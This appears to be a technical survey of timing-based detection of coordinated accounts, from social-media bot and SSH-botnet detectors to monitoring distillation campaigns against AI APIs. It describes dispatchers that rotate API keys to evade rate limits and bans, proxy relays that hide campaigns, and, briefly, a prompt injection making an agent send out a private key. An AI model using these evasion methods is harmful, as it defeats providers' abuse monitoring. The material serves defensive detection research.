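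*DeBot* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2016) is based on the premise that people cannot stay closely synchronised for long. It compares the timing of accounts' posts using a "warped" correlation, which stretches or compresses the time axis slightly until two streams line up as well as possible. This allows it to detect synchrony despite small delays. For example, if one account posts at 0, 60 and 200 seconds and another at 2, 65 and 203, the two match almost perfectly after warping. Simply correlating their post counts in each second would give a result of about zero, because no two posts share a second.

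Unrelated streams match more easily when a detector allows more warping of their timing, so each match must be based on many posts. In Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen's *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities*, the expected number of false positives among a billion users falls to nearly zero once accounts share more than 40 synchronous posts.

Warping is also slow, and comparing every pair of accounts on Twitter this way would be impossible. *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017) describes DeBot, which first collects tweets from the public stream. It then sorts the accounts into buckets with a hash function designed to group similar rhythms even when one lags behind the other. DeBot treats accounts in the same bucket as suspects and records all their activity for a further period. It then calculates warped correlations for these suspects only and clusters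 them. Because this last step uses new data, a pair that matched by luck the first time has to match again.

Chavoshi and colleagues report a precision of 94%. DeBot had collected about 545,000 accounts by September 2016, and more than 730,000 by March 2017 according to the University of New Mexico's *What is DeBot?* (2017). If that precision held across the archive, about 33,000 of the accounts collected by September 2016 were not bots.

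RTbust needs even less agreement between accounts, because it looks for similar habits instead of simultaneous posts. In *RTBUST*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) collected all 10 million retweets in Italian from two weeks of June 2018 and plotted the time of each retweet against that of the original tweet. Ordinary users mostly retweeted tweets that were a few minutes old. Some suspicious accounts retweeted almost everything within seconds, while others worked in sessions of equal length or went back through old tweets in order.

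To find such patterns automatically, RTbust describes each account by the times of its retweets and of the original tweets. One neural network compresses this record to eight numbers and a second tries to reconstruct the record from them, so the numbers have to capture whatever is regular about the account. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of similar accounts. RTbust labels all accounts in these groups as bots and the rest as humans, on the theory that people vary more than programs do.

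Mazza and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 accounts they had labelled by hand, half of them bots. RTbust found 81% of the bots with a precision of 93%. The best competing method found 90%, but its precision was 66%. When a simpler statistical technique replaced the neural network that compresses the data, RTbust found 95% of the bots, but its precision was 51%, about what it would be if every account were called a bot.

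The labels may be unreliable, since Mazza and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised only about 24% of sophisticated bots. The test set also has an unusually high share of bots. RTbust flagged about 6% of the human accounts in the set, so if only one account in twenty were a bot, about 60% of its alarms would be false.

### Bursts of reviews

Bursts can link accounts that have acted together only once or twice. When a product suddenly receives many reviews, the reviewers may be customers who saw a television commercial or people paid to write reviews. *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) assumes that most reviewers in the same burst are of the same kind, either genuine customers or spammers.

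One method for finding fake reviewers divides each product's review history into two-week periods, smooths the counts and marks the peaks that rise above the product's average. In about 211,000 reviews of software on Amazon, it found 10,251 bursts, which included 4,465 reviewers who had written more than one review. The method then links all reviewers who appear in the same burst. It gives each reviewer a starting probability of being a spammer, based on how many of their reviews Amazon had marked as verified purchases. It repeatedly updates each probability using those of the linked reviewers until the values stop changing. This raises the probability for reviewers who keep appearing in bursts with likely spammers.

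No list of real spammers existed to check the results against, so Fei and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they trained a program to tell the reviews of supposed spammers from those of supposed honest reviewers by wording alone, which the detector had hardly used. The program was right 78% of the time for reviews inside bursts, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, three employees of an online shop examined 50 reviewers from each group. On average, they judged 38 of the supposed spammers and one of the supposed honest reviewers to be spammers.

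When a simpler version of the detector used only the burst links and purchase records, the judges agreed with it on 28 of 50 spammers. Agreement rose to 38 when the detector also used each reviewer's behavior, such as how far their ratings strayed from other people's and how similar their reviews were to one another. The bursts helped choose which reviewers to examine together, but most of the confidence came from other evidence.

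Later work looked for reviewers who repeatedly appear together. In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) link reviewers whose own busy periods coincide on the same products. This repeated overlap is harder to explain by one successful commercial.

### Learning who influences whom

All of these detectors depend on an assumption about what coordination looks like, such as an hour-long window or a two-week burst, and real campaigns don't always fit it. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, among accounts Twitter suspended, related posts were less than six hours apart in one case and more than half a week apart in another.

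Their alternative, AMDN-HAGE, learns the delays from the data. It extends the Hawkes process to many accounts at once, so that a post by one account can raise the rate at which another posts. A standard Hawkes process fixes the form of this influence in advance, but AMDN-HAGE learns it with a neural network that uses past events to predict which account will act next and when. To predict well, the network has to learn which accounts tend to follow which, and it represents this as a position for each account in an abstract space. A second part of the model sorts these positions into groups, and training alternates between the two parts. A small group that stands apart from the rest is the suspected campaign.

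The test used 312 accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election, and 1,713 ordinary accounts that had discussed the election. Without labels, AMDN-HAGE reached an AUC of 0.90, or 0.94 with a different method for the final grouping, compared with 0.69 for a standard Hawkes process. At its normal setting, 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the agency, but it found only 56% of the agency's accounts.

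The ground truth here is better than in most studies because the US Congress had published a list of the accounts after its own investigation, but it covers only one campaign. Each input sequence consists of an account's post and the retweets and replies that followed, so it already shows who responded to whom as well as when.

Sharma and colleagues also applied the model to 119,000 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19, where no such list existed. It found two groups of several thousand accounts each. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in each group, compared with 7.5% overall. The difference is in the expected direction, but they don't use it to calculate precision. Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons besides coordination, and it had not caught every offender.

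### Accounts run by language models

None of these tests included accounts run by language models, because even the newest data come from the pandemic. More recent work has focused on reducing the resources that detection needs. *BotHash* (2025) encodes each account's activity as a string of characters and uses hashing to find the labelled accounts with the most similar strings. It needs no training, which helps when new kinds of bots appear faster than people can label them.

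A language model can give every account its own wording, so copied text is no longer a dependable clue. If one program decides when each account posts and the model only supplies the text, the accounts will share a rhythm as older bots did, and DeBot or SynchroTrap should work as before. But an operator could also run each account as a separate agent that reads and responds to its own feed. These accounts would post at nearly the same time when they react to the same post, as human followers do, but faster. Close synchrony would then still be good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence of coordination, because agents belonging to a thousand different people could produce it too.

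### Fans, activists and newsrooms

The standing objection to every detector described above is that people synchronise without being bots or taking orders from anyone. Fans share a new song within minutes of its release, activists agree on an hour to post a slogan, and newsrooms publish the same agency report at almost the same time.

RTbust's largest discovery was a group of almost 300 accounts that retweeted hardly anyone except the Italian pop singer Valerio Scanu and an account called ArmataScanu, or "Scanu army". Mazza and colleagues call the group a botnet, and its retweets do show the regular patterns they associate with automation. But devoted fans using a retweeting tool might leave the same patterns, and Mazza and colleagues did not test that possibility.

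One way to separate coordination from shared interest is to check whether the same accounts act together on many unrelated targets. Fans of a singer may all Like the singer's Page on the same evening, but they have no reason to also Like the Pages of a plumber in Ohio and a diet pill brand together. CopyCatch's definition benefits from this because it requires a group to Like several Pages, each within its own time window. The test works less well for activists, who may support a dozen related causes and hear about each through the same channels.

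A monitor can also help separate coordinated accounts from fans by checking whether they share IP addresses. Fans connect from their own homes and phones, while the spam accounts that Cao and colleagues studied uploaded their photos from a handful of addresses. But unrelated people can also share an address through a university or mobile network, and a few addresses on Facebook had more than 100,000 users a day.

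DeBot relies on how precisely and persistently accounts post together. Excited fans may post in the same minute, but they won't stay within a few seconds of each other for 40 posts. This test rules out people who type their own posts, but not legitimate users of automation. For example, a newsroom may publish to ten centrally controlled accounts through one scheduling tool. Mazza and colleagues found many harmless bots of this general kind among the most active accounts and removed them before their analysis.

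Another response is to accept the objection and define coordination more broadly. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021), which applies AMDN-HAGE to tweets about vaccines, counts accounts as coordinated if they are centrally controlled, colluding or "jointly motivated". Under that definition a fan club is a correct detection, but a detection no longer implies that anyone controls the accounts.

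Other evidence can help separate genuine enthusiasts from hired reviewers. Fei and colleagues examined a case in which seven people reviewed one software product within two weeks in autumn 2007. A commercial could have explained the burst, but six of the seven had never made a verified purchase, six had written at least three reviews in a single day, and six had reviewed other products of the same brand at around the same time, sometimes with exactly the same text. Almost all the favourable reviews arrived in that burst, while the one-star reviews came afterwards at random.

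## What did network intrusion detection learn from timing?

Network defenders faced attacks from many weak sources long before AI agents existed. The closest precedent is password guessing over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. Servers can block an address after a few failed attempts, so attackers divide the guesses among many hijacked machines. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes one victim's log, in which the attacking machines tried usernames in order, starting at "aaa", and stayed almost perfectly synchronized. Yet the server received only 216 attempts in 32 hours, from about 138 addresses. According to *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013), one botnet (a network of infected computers under a single controller) guessed passwords at this low rate and kept breaking into Linux machines for several years.

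### Watching the whole site's failure rate

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, searched eight years of logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 employees and visitors, for stealthy password-guessing attacks spread across many machines. They first removed every machine that had at least 20 failed logins and no successful ones on one server within an hour, because a simple rule catches those. Many of the remaining attackers looked much like people who had forgotten their passwords.

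The detector therefore starts with the whole site. It counts the failures in each block of 100 password logins. The laboratory had about five such blocks a day. Blocks of logins work better than blocks of time, because two failures out of four logins in a quiet hour mean much less than 25 out of 50. Honest users failed about 7 times per block, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Independent logins would vary less, but some people are more error-prone than others, and someone who fails once may well fail again.

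A CUSUM then detects any lasting rise. For each block, it adds the number of failures minus 12 to a running sum, where 12 is the normal average plus an allowance of 5. In normal times the sum stays near zero. An attack that adds ten failures per block raises the sum by about five per block, so the sum passes the threshold of 20 after roughly five blocks, when the attacker has made 50 guesses over one day. An attacker who made fewer than about 45 guesses a day across all machines could expect to escape detection.

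The model predicts one false alarm per 3,720 blocks at this threshold, or about four in eight years. (Javed and Paxson give 16, which doesn't match their own rate.) When they removed the attackers from the data and ran the detector on the rest, it raised 12 false alarms. Real failures evidently cluster more than the model predicts, even though it was fitted to the same site.

An alarm shows only that something happened during a certain period, so the detector must then identify who took part. It estimates when the attack began by subtracting the expected delay from the time of the alarm. It then excludes the machine with the most failures and checks whether the alarm would still have gone off. In about three-quarters of cases it would not, which means a single attacker was responsible, and Javed and Paxson set those cases aside.

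In the remaining cases, they dismissed failed logins by anyone who had previously logged in from the same machine with the same username or one that differed by a single character. They then looked, partly by hand, for "coordination glue", their term for the remaining machines trying the same servers or the same usernames. When the targets had little in common, they fell back on timing.

The procedure found 99 attack periods, nine of which were false alarms. The other 90 involved 9,306 attacking machines and formed 35 campaigns. In 62 of the 90 periods the machines shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root". The procedure wrongly included only 37 harmless machines among the attackers. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them.

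Nobody had a full list of the attacks, so these figures can't show how many the detector missed. Many of the campaigns would also have set off a simpler alarm that counted each machine's attempts across the whole site. A few would not have, including one in which 88 machines made about nine attempts an hour each and tried only six usernames, all valid at the laboratory.

Javed and Paxson learned the most from timing when they compared two sites. During a campaign in autumn 2009, login attempts at the laboratory and at decoy servers in Norway sped up, slowed down and paused in the same pattern, with a lag between the two sites. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr instead link the machines in such campaigns by their software, reasoning that an attacker would probably use the same tool everywhere to save effort.

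### Infected machines that respond together

Failed logins can reveal password guessers, but other infected machines can be detected by their shared timing, because a botnet's controller sends the same order to many machines and they carry it out at about the same time. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) describes a detector that groups the computers on a local network by the outside server they connect to. In each time window, it checks whether more than half of a group did something suspicious, such as scanning other machines or sending spam.

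One such window could be a coincidence, so BotSniffer keeps a running score for each group. Suppose a botnet's machines respond together in 80% of windows and an ordinary group does so in 15%. A joint response then adds ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 to the score, and a window without one subtracts ln(0.85/0.20) = 1.45. With the error rates Gu and colleagues chose, BotSniffer raises an alarm when the score reaches 5.29. Unlike CUSUM, it can also clear a group, which it does when the score falls to −4.60. Four joint responses in a row are enough for an alarm, and four windows in a row without one are enough to clear the group.

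The calculation treats the windows as independent, but a single order to scan can keep machines busy for hours. This gives the detector plenty of evidence against a real botnet. But the detector also counts one harmless cause several times if it lasts for several windows.

BotSniffer also compares the text of the machines' chat messages, because many botnets at the time received commands through chat channels. It detected all eight botnets in the tests, although Gu and colleagues had built or modified five of them. On 189 days of ordinary chat traffic from their university, it wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers. All 11 errors came from a version of the detection test that examines the messages reaching a single computer. One occurred when several people in a channel typed long rows of "@" signs at about the same time.

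A botnet whose machines use different servers, or pass orders among themselves, would escape this grouping. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) therefore groups machines by the pattern of their traffic, regardless of its destination. For each connection, the system records the number of flows per hour, packets per flow, bytes per packet and bytes per second over a day. It separately groups machines that do the same suspicious things, such as scanning the same ports. It then flags machines as suspects if they are grouped together in both ways.

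BotMiner found all eight botnets in its tests and all but two of the 374 infected machines. But the recording of the largest botnet contained only control traffic, so the team assumed that BotMiner would have detected the scanning. On ten days of campus traffic, BotMiner wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day, many of them because people had downloaded software from sites not on its list of popular ones. Similar traffic patterns and downloads are each common among innocent machines, so BotMiner's accuracy comes from requiring both.

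### Beaconing

Some infected machines check in with a control server on a schedule to fetch commands, which is called beaconing. The bots that Gu and colleagues imitated checked in at intervals ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. Testing whether the gaps between requests have a coefficient of variation close to 0 detects this regularity only if the bot sends one request per check-in. A bot that sends three requests, one second apart, every five minutes produces repeating gaps of 1, 1 and 298 seconds. Their coefficient of variation is 1.40 and B is 0.17, so the stream looks burstier than random timing even though the bot follows a fixed schedule.

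BotSniffer uses autocorrelation, which compares a record of traffic with a copy of itself shifted in time:

R(d) = Σ (X(t) − μ)(X(t − d) − μ) / Σ (X(t) − μ)²

Here X(t) is the traffic in time slot t, μ is its average and d is the shift. If the shift is five minutes, each group of three requests lines up with the next group and R comes close to 1. R also peaks at ten minutes, fifteen minutes and so on. Ordinary browsing produces few such peaks in R.

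In tests on single machines, this method caught all four bots that kept to a schedule. It still caught them when Gu and colleagues varied the timing of each packet by up to 10% of the period and added stray packets. It failed on a bot that waited a random time of up to ten minutes before each check-in. BotSniffer's group test caught that bot because the infected machines still scanned and sent spam in the same time windows. Measuring how much the gaps between check-ins varied might also have worked. If every wait from zero to ten minutes is equally likely, the gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.58, so the check-ins are more regular than a Poisson process and much more regular than most people's activity.

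Traffic that repeats at regular intervals often has an innocent explanation. In about five hours of normal web traffic, autocorrelation flagged 52 servers. The harmless causes included programs that check for new email and two computers that repeatedly checked a website for the next bus time. Javed and Paxson needed to remove automated logins from their data, so they tested whether each machine's logins fell evenly across the seconds of the minute and the minutes of the hour, as a person's should. One machine that failed the test had been running a legitimate job every six minutes for a year. The local administrators had forgotten some of the automated jobs found this way, or had never known about them.

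### Matching encrypted connections

An intruder who wants to hide may log in to one hijacked computer and from there to the next. These computers are called stepping stones, and the victim sees only the last one. If the connections are encrypted, a monitor can't match the text going into a stepping stone with the text coming out, but it can still record when packets pass.

Someone typing commands pauses to read and think. When they start again, the keystroke reaches the stepping stone and leaves it a fraction of a second later, so the incoming and outgoing connections fall silent and resume together. Suppose each connection resumes after a pause 60 times in half an hour, and a monitor counts a match when the two resume within a tenth of a second. By the formula for chance coincidences, two unrelated connections would match 2 × 0.1 × 60 × 60 / 1,800 = 0.4 times on average, while a connection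 and its relayed copy would match nearly 60 times.

*Detecting Stepping Stones* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) used packet sizes and timing to detect logins relayed through intermediate machines on a site's internet link. The method performed well on large traffic records, including for encrypted connections. But it also found many people who routinely logged in this way for legitimate reasons, so a site needs a policy on which chains of connections it allows. *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* also compares the gaps between packets, because encryption prevents comparing their content. An intruder can weaken the match by delaying packets along the way.

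Unlike most other timing methods, stepping-stone detection doesn't require a theory of how attackers behave, because it compares two records of the same actions. However, the monitor has to observe both sides of the relay.

### Why good results in the laboratory often fail in use

Stefan Axelsson argued in 1999 that because almost everything on a network is harmless, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms. On its worst day, BotMiner wrongly flagged nine of 871 harmless machines, or about 1%. If a botnet of four machines had also been active and BotMiner had found all of them, they would have made up less than a third of the machines it flagged.

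In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators of real networks seldom used machine learning to find attacks, despite extensive research on it. Part of their answer is that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from millions of examples of spam, but an anomaly detector has to recognise new attacks after learning mostly from normal traffic. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common.

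Sommer and Paxson also argue that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in a task like recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Another problem is what they call the semantic gap, the difference between detecting unusual activity and identifying an attack. For example, a detector can report that a computer contacts a server at exact intervals, but an analyst still has to find out that the server lists bus times. Finally, realistic test data are scarce, and attackers change their behaviour once they know how a detector works.

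Stanford lecture slides that draw on this work recommend narrowing a detector's scope, measuring activity over suitable intervals, and giving analysts information for checking alarms quickly. Javed and Paxson's system fits this advice well. It looks for one kind of attack, compares the site with its own past activity, and gives analysts a list of machines and the targets they shared.

### A language model that looks for bursts

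Language models might narrow the semantic gap, because they can read a log and explain why an entry matters. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann tested this in August 2026 in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, using a detector that needs no training examples. It sorts each user's log entries by time and divides them into overlapping windows of five or ten entries. One language model gives each window about twenty risk scores between 0 and 1, for behaviour such as activity outside working hours or copying files to a USB stick. In some versions, this first model also receives similar windows from the user's past. A second model reads the scores in time order, twenty windows at a time, and labels each window as malicious or benign. Its prompt states that malicious windows come in bursts, and that a low-scoring window may be malicious if its neighbours score high.

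The tests used two simulated datasets. CERT r5.2 covers 18 months at an imaginary company where 99 of 2,000 employees steal data or sabotage systems. PicoDomain covers three days of an outside attack on a small office network. The table shows results for the best version of the detector on each dataset. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of malicious windows that the detector catches. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

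| | CERT r5.2 | PicoDomain |
|---|---|---|
| Windows tested | 9,571 | 2,741 |
| Malicious windows | 46% | 36% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 36.6% |
| Recall | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| F1 | 64.1% | 50.9% |
| Harmless windows flagged | 86% | 83% |
| F1 if every window is flagged | 63.1% | 53.5% |

On PicoDomain, the detector flagged harmless windows as often as malicious ones, which Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge is no better than chance. On CERT r5.2 it did better than chance, but its F1 was only one point above what flagging every window would score. They report large gains over an earlier language-model detector but say the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

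Even the small gain on CERT r5.2 may not come from recognising attacks. The windows overlap and advance one entry at a time, so a single malicious entry can cause as many as ten consecutive windows to count as malicious. The bursts are therefore partly a result of how the data were divided. The tests also used only windows in and around known attacks, which favours a model built on the assumption that attacks come in bursts. Precision would be far lower in a live stream.

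The two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, were both small and old by late 2026, and a stronger model might score the windows better. On PicoDomain, though, the window format was probably also an obstacle, because the attack was largely beaconing and five consecutive log entries seldom contain enough check-ins to show a schedule. Autocorrelation over a few hours of traffic would be a more natural test.

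### Which lessons apply to AI agents

A company that serves a model, or a firm that routes its agents through one proxy, has a central log much like the Berkeley laboratory's. A campaign spread over hundreds of accounts also appears in that log as many sources that each do very little. Javed and Paxson's design would need few changes to detect it. A monitor could count refusals, guardrail warnings and failed tool calls per thousand requests, use CUSUM to detect a lasting rise, and then check which of the accounts active at that time shared targets or wording.

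Monitoring the site-wide failure rate works only if the attack causes failures. A wrong password is recorded as a failure, but almost every request in a distillation campaign gets a normal answer, so the failure rate would not change. The monitor would need another site-wide measure, such as the share of requests that ask for detailed reasoning, but legitimate users' demand for detailed reasoning also changes from week to week.

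Botnet detectors also rely on infected machines staying in contact with their controller. An agent that reads an injected instruction on a web page may not contact the attacker until it sends the stolen data. Injected agents don't have to act at the same time either, because their users' requests determine when they act.

The biggest difference is how many attempts an attacker needs. The Berkeley detector could let about 50 guesses through before it raised an alarm, because guesses so rarely succeed. Only two of the 9,306 attacking machines got in. One injected message may be enough to make an AI agent send out a private key, and a single event has no gaps to measure. Timing can't stop that first theft, but it may help the firm find other agents that received a version of the same message.

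## Can timing link the accounts behind an attack on a model?

The distillation campaigns against Claude are the best-documented case of one party using many accounts on an AI service, and timing was part of the evidence in at least one of them. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It described DeepSeek's traffic as synchronized across accounts, and took "identical patterns, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing" as signs of load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts to get more done and avoid detection. But it identified the laboratories mainly from network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Anthropic published no timestamps and no method for measuring coordination, so outsiders can't tell how much timing contributed.

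The laboratories mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

### Newer and larger campaigns

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a campaign by Alibaba that produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Other campaigns sent far fewer requests per account. Xiaomi sent 400,000 requests over 20 days through 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days and averaged fewer than six per account per day, less than many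 office workers send.

When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A method that links accounts by their shared software would therefore have found the proxy service, but an investigator would still have had to work out which customer sent each request.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack, and that its classifier blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. The classifier looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and accounts whose requests look ordinary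 can still escape it. Khilar cites an earlier experiment in which a content test identified only 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts, although nearly all the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. Khilar's November study examines whether timing can find the rest.

### Workers, keys and dispatchers

The study starts from the software a campaign runs. This software has workers, which are processes that send requests, and a list of API keys, one for each account. The provider sees which key each request uses but not the workers.

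Most workers run in a closed loop, in which they send a request, wait for the complete answer, pause briefly and send the next one. Each request therefore starts shortly after an earlier answer ends, and the provider's log records this timing even if the two requests use different keys. In an open loop, the sender doesn't wait for answers. A relay usually works this way because it forwards requests whenever its customers make them.

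The dispatcher decides which key carries the next request. Dispatchers are common in legitimate software too, and users of open-source coding tools have asked for key rotation so that they don't run into rate limits. Khilar tested these:

| Dispatcher | How it chooses a key | What it leaves in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | All workers take the next key from one list | Keys close together on the list are busy together |
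| Separate counters | Each worker goes through the list by itself | Each key has a fixed successor |
| Shuffle | Picks a key at random for each request | Keys take turns |
| Consistent hashing | Computes the key from the task's ID | Keys take turns |
| Least busy | Picks the key with the fewest requests in progress | Keys take turns, but mostly over longer periods |
| Sticky | Keeps a key for a while, then moves on | Keys take turns over longer periods |
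| Rotation on refusal | Keeps a key until the provider refuses it for exceeding its quota | Another key starts right after a refusal |
| Hedging | Sends each request on two keys and uses the first answer | Keys take turns |
| Pinning | Gives each worker its own key | Nothing that honest batch jobs don't also leave |
| Relay with random keys | Forwards customers' requests as they come | Nothing, if the customers are independent |

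### Why the accounts take turns

The detectors built for Facebook, Twitter and botnets look for sources that act at the same moments. A pool of closed-loop workers, each of which waits for a reply before sending its next request, produces the opposite pattern. If eight workers share forty keys, there are never more than eight requests in progress. When a worker finishes with one key, it soon starts a request on another, so the number of busy keys barely changes while individual keys switch on and off. Forty independent customers have no such limit, and the number of busy keys will sometimes be much higher or lower than usual by chance.

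Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio. Let Xᵢ be the number of requests in progress on key i at a given moment, and N the total for all M keys. Then

R = Var(N) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M))

When keys are independent, the variance of their total equals the sum of their variances, so R = 1. R falls below 1 when keys take turns, because their fluctuations partly cancel, and rises above 1 when keys are busy at the same time.

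For workers that are each busy a fraction p of the time and pick keys at random, the ratio is

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

Suppose that each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time. The number of requests in progress then averages 6.4, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the forty keys add up to 6.27, so R is 1.28/6.27, or about 0.2. The variance of the total is therefore about a fifth of what it would be if the keys were independent. R doesn't depend on the number of workers, but it does depend on how busy they are. If they were busy only half the time, R would rise to 0.51, so a campaign is easier to detect when it keeps its workers busy.

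When an open loop sends requests at random moments on random keys, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean and R is 1.

The same accounts can take turns and still produce the synchronized traffic that Anthropic describes. If a campaign runs from nine to six, all its accounts are active during the same hours but take turns from second to second. To separate the two effects, Khilar divides time into blocks of, for example, 20 seconds and subtracts each block's average before calculating R, which removes slow changes such as working hours. Varying the block length also shows how long a dispatcher uses each key before switching. If it uses each one for a minute, the keys look independent within blocks of a few seconds and take turns within blocks of several minutes.

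### The wave left by a shared counter

A shared counter leaves a more specific pattern. Suppose each of the eight workers waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second, so together they send two requests a second. With forty keys on the list, each key is used once every 20 seconds and is busy for three of them. The next key on the list starts half a second later, so the two are busy together for 2.5 seconds of every 20. At any moment, about six neighbouring keys are busy, and this group moves along the list and wraps around to the start.

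The correlation between two keys follows from their overlap:

correlation = (overlap/T − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Here T is the time between a key's turns, 20 seconds, and q is the share of time it is busy, 0.15. Adjacent keys have a correlation of 0.80, and keys three places apart have a correlation of 0.41. Keys ten places apart are never busy together, so their correlation is −0.18. On live traffic, the predicted correlations differed from the measured ones by only 0.015 to 0.020 on average. Khilar made the predictions using only each pool's own delays and answer lengths, without fitting anything to the correlation pattern.

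An analyst who sees only some of the keys can easily misread this pattern. In a first trial, neighbouring keys making up half of the ring had an R of 2.58, which looks like strong synchrony, while the keys in randomly chosen halves took turns.

The provider doesn't know the order of the attacker's list but can recover it with Khilar's method, which calculates the correlation between every pair of keys and searches the resulting table for a wave that goes around a ring once. The table's two leading eigenvectors, which correspond to a sine and a cosine, give each key an angle on the ring. Sorting the keys by angle reproduces the attacker's list, and an investigator could use that order to predict which key the campaign will use next after a ban.

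If each worker keeps its own counter, a worker that finishes on one key always moves to the next key on the list. An analyst can detect this by counting which key starts a request just after an answer ends, because each key will be followed by the same key more often than by any other. With a shared counter, no key has a usual successor, because the other workers take a varying number of keys before the worker finishes. On average, a worker's next key with a shared counter is as many places down the list as there are workers.

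The provider can also estimate the number of workers from the log. If a pool sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds per request, including the pause before it, the pool has eight workers. The provider can measure how long each answer takes, but has to estimate the pause from how soon new requests tend to follow finished ones. In two live runs, 13 of 14 estimates for pools of constantly busy workers were within 0.4 of the true number. The other estimate was 9.1 for eight workers that waited a random time of up to six seconds before each request. Hedging caused a larger error, with an estimate of more than nine for six workers, because each worker sends every request twice.

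### Tests on a live server

Khilar ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on one graphics processor behind a gateway that logged every request. About 400 simulated people used the model alongside pools run by different dispatchers, some built with LiteLLM, a tool for routing requests to models. A classifier sorted groups of keys by dispatcher, using thresholds that Khilar fixed in simulation before any live run.

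In the main run, with 703 keys, it labelled all twelve groups correctly, including the three harmless ones with no shared dispatcher. It reasonably labelled LiteLLM's least-busy router as sticky, since about 85% of the router's follow-up requests went back to the same key. It labelled the legitimate company's ten keys as a shuffle.

A second run used longer answers and overloaded the server until it interrupted requests almost 49,000 times. The classifier got eleven of twelve right. Its one mistake was to report synchrony in a relay with random keys, because an overloaded server makes every answer take longer at the same time. This can only raise R, so it may hide turn-taking but can't make it appear where there is none. Slow rings, which Khilar had expected to disappear under this load, remained at least as clear as before, because the correlation depends on overlapping answers and hardly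 at all on how long the counter takes to go around.

For a third run, with 742 keys, Khilar placed two copies of the model behind the gateway and limited each key to 15 requests a minute. Random groups of 40 simulated people had average ratios of 1.004 and 0.998, which suggests that load balancing did not create false turn-taking among unrelated users. The classifier flagged all five dispatchers in the run that Khilar had not used when setting the thresholds. When the gateway refused a request from a rotating pool, another key in that pool started a request within 0.3 seconds far more often than expected by chance, by 20 to 55 standard deviations.

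### From a few known accounts to the rest

A provider is more likely to start with a few accounts exposed by a content filter or a stolen credit card than with a complete group of suspects. Khilar calls these few accounts the seed and ranks all other keys by how well they fit with it. A key can score highly if it is busy when the seed is idle, if its requests start within a second of the seed's answers ending (or the reverse), or if it is busy at the same time as the seed. To choose among these three scores, the method hides each seed account in turn and checks which score is best at finding it again.

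The table shows the results for seeds that contain 20% of a pool. The last column gives the share of correct keys when the provider takes as many top-ranked keys as the pool contains. A dash means Khilar gives no figure.

| Dispatcher | AUC among 703 keys, whole run | AUC among 742 keys, after 20 minutes | Correct keys at the top of the ranking, 703-key run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate company (shuffle) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
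| Hedging | – | 0.98 | – |
| Shuffle | 0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | 72% |
| Consistent hashing | – | 0.94 | – |
| Separate counters | 0.90 | – | 59% |
| Rotation on refusal | – | 0.79–0.81 | – |
| Least busy | 0.76 | – | 29% |
| Sticky, 60 seconds | – | 0.64–0.74 | – |
| Shared counter | – | 0.72 | – |
| Agents, one key per task | 0.50 | – | – |

Khilar chose this analysis for the 703-key run only after seeing the data. So before the 742-key run, Khilar froze the code and predicted an AUC of at least 0.85 within 20 minutes. The AUC met that target with shuffling, hashing, hedging and the company's pool.

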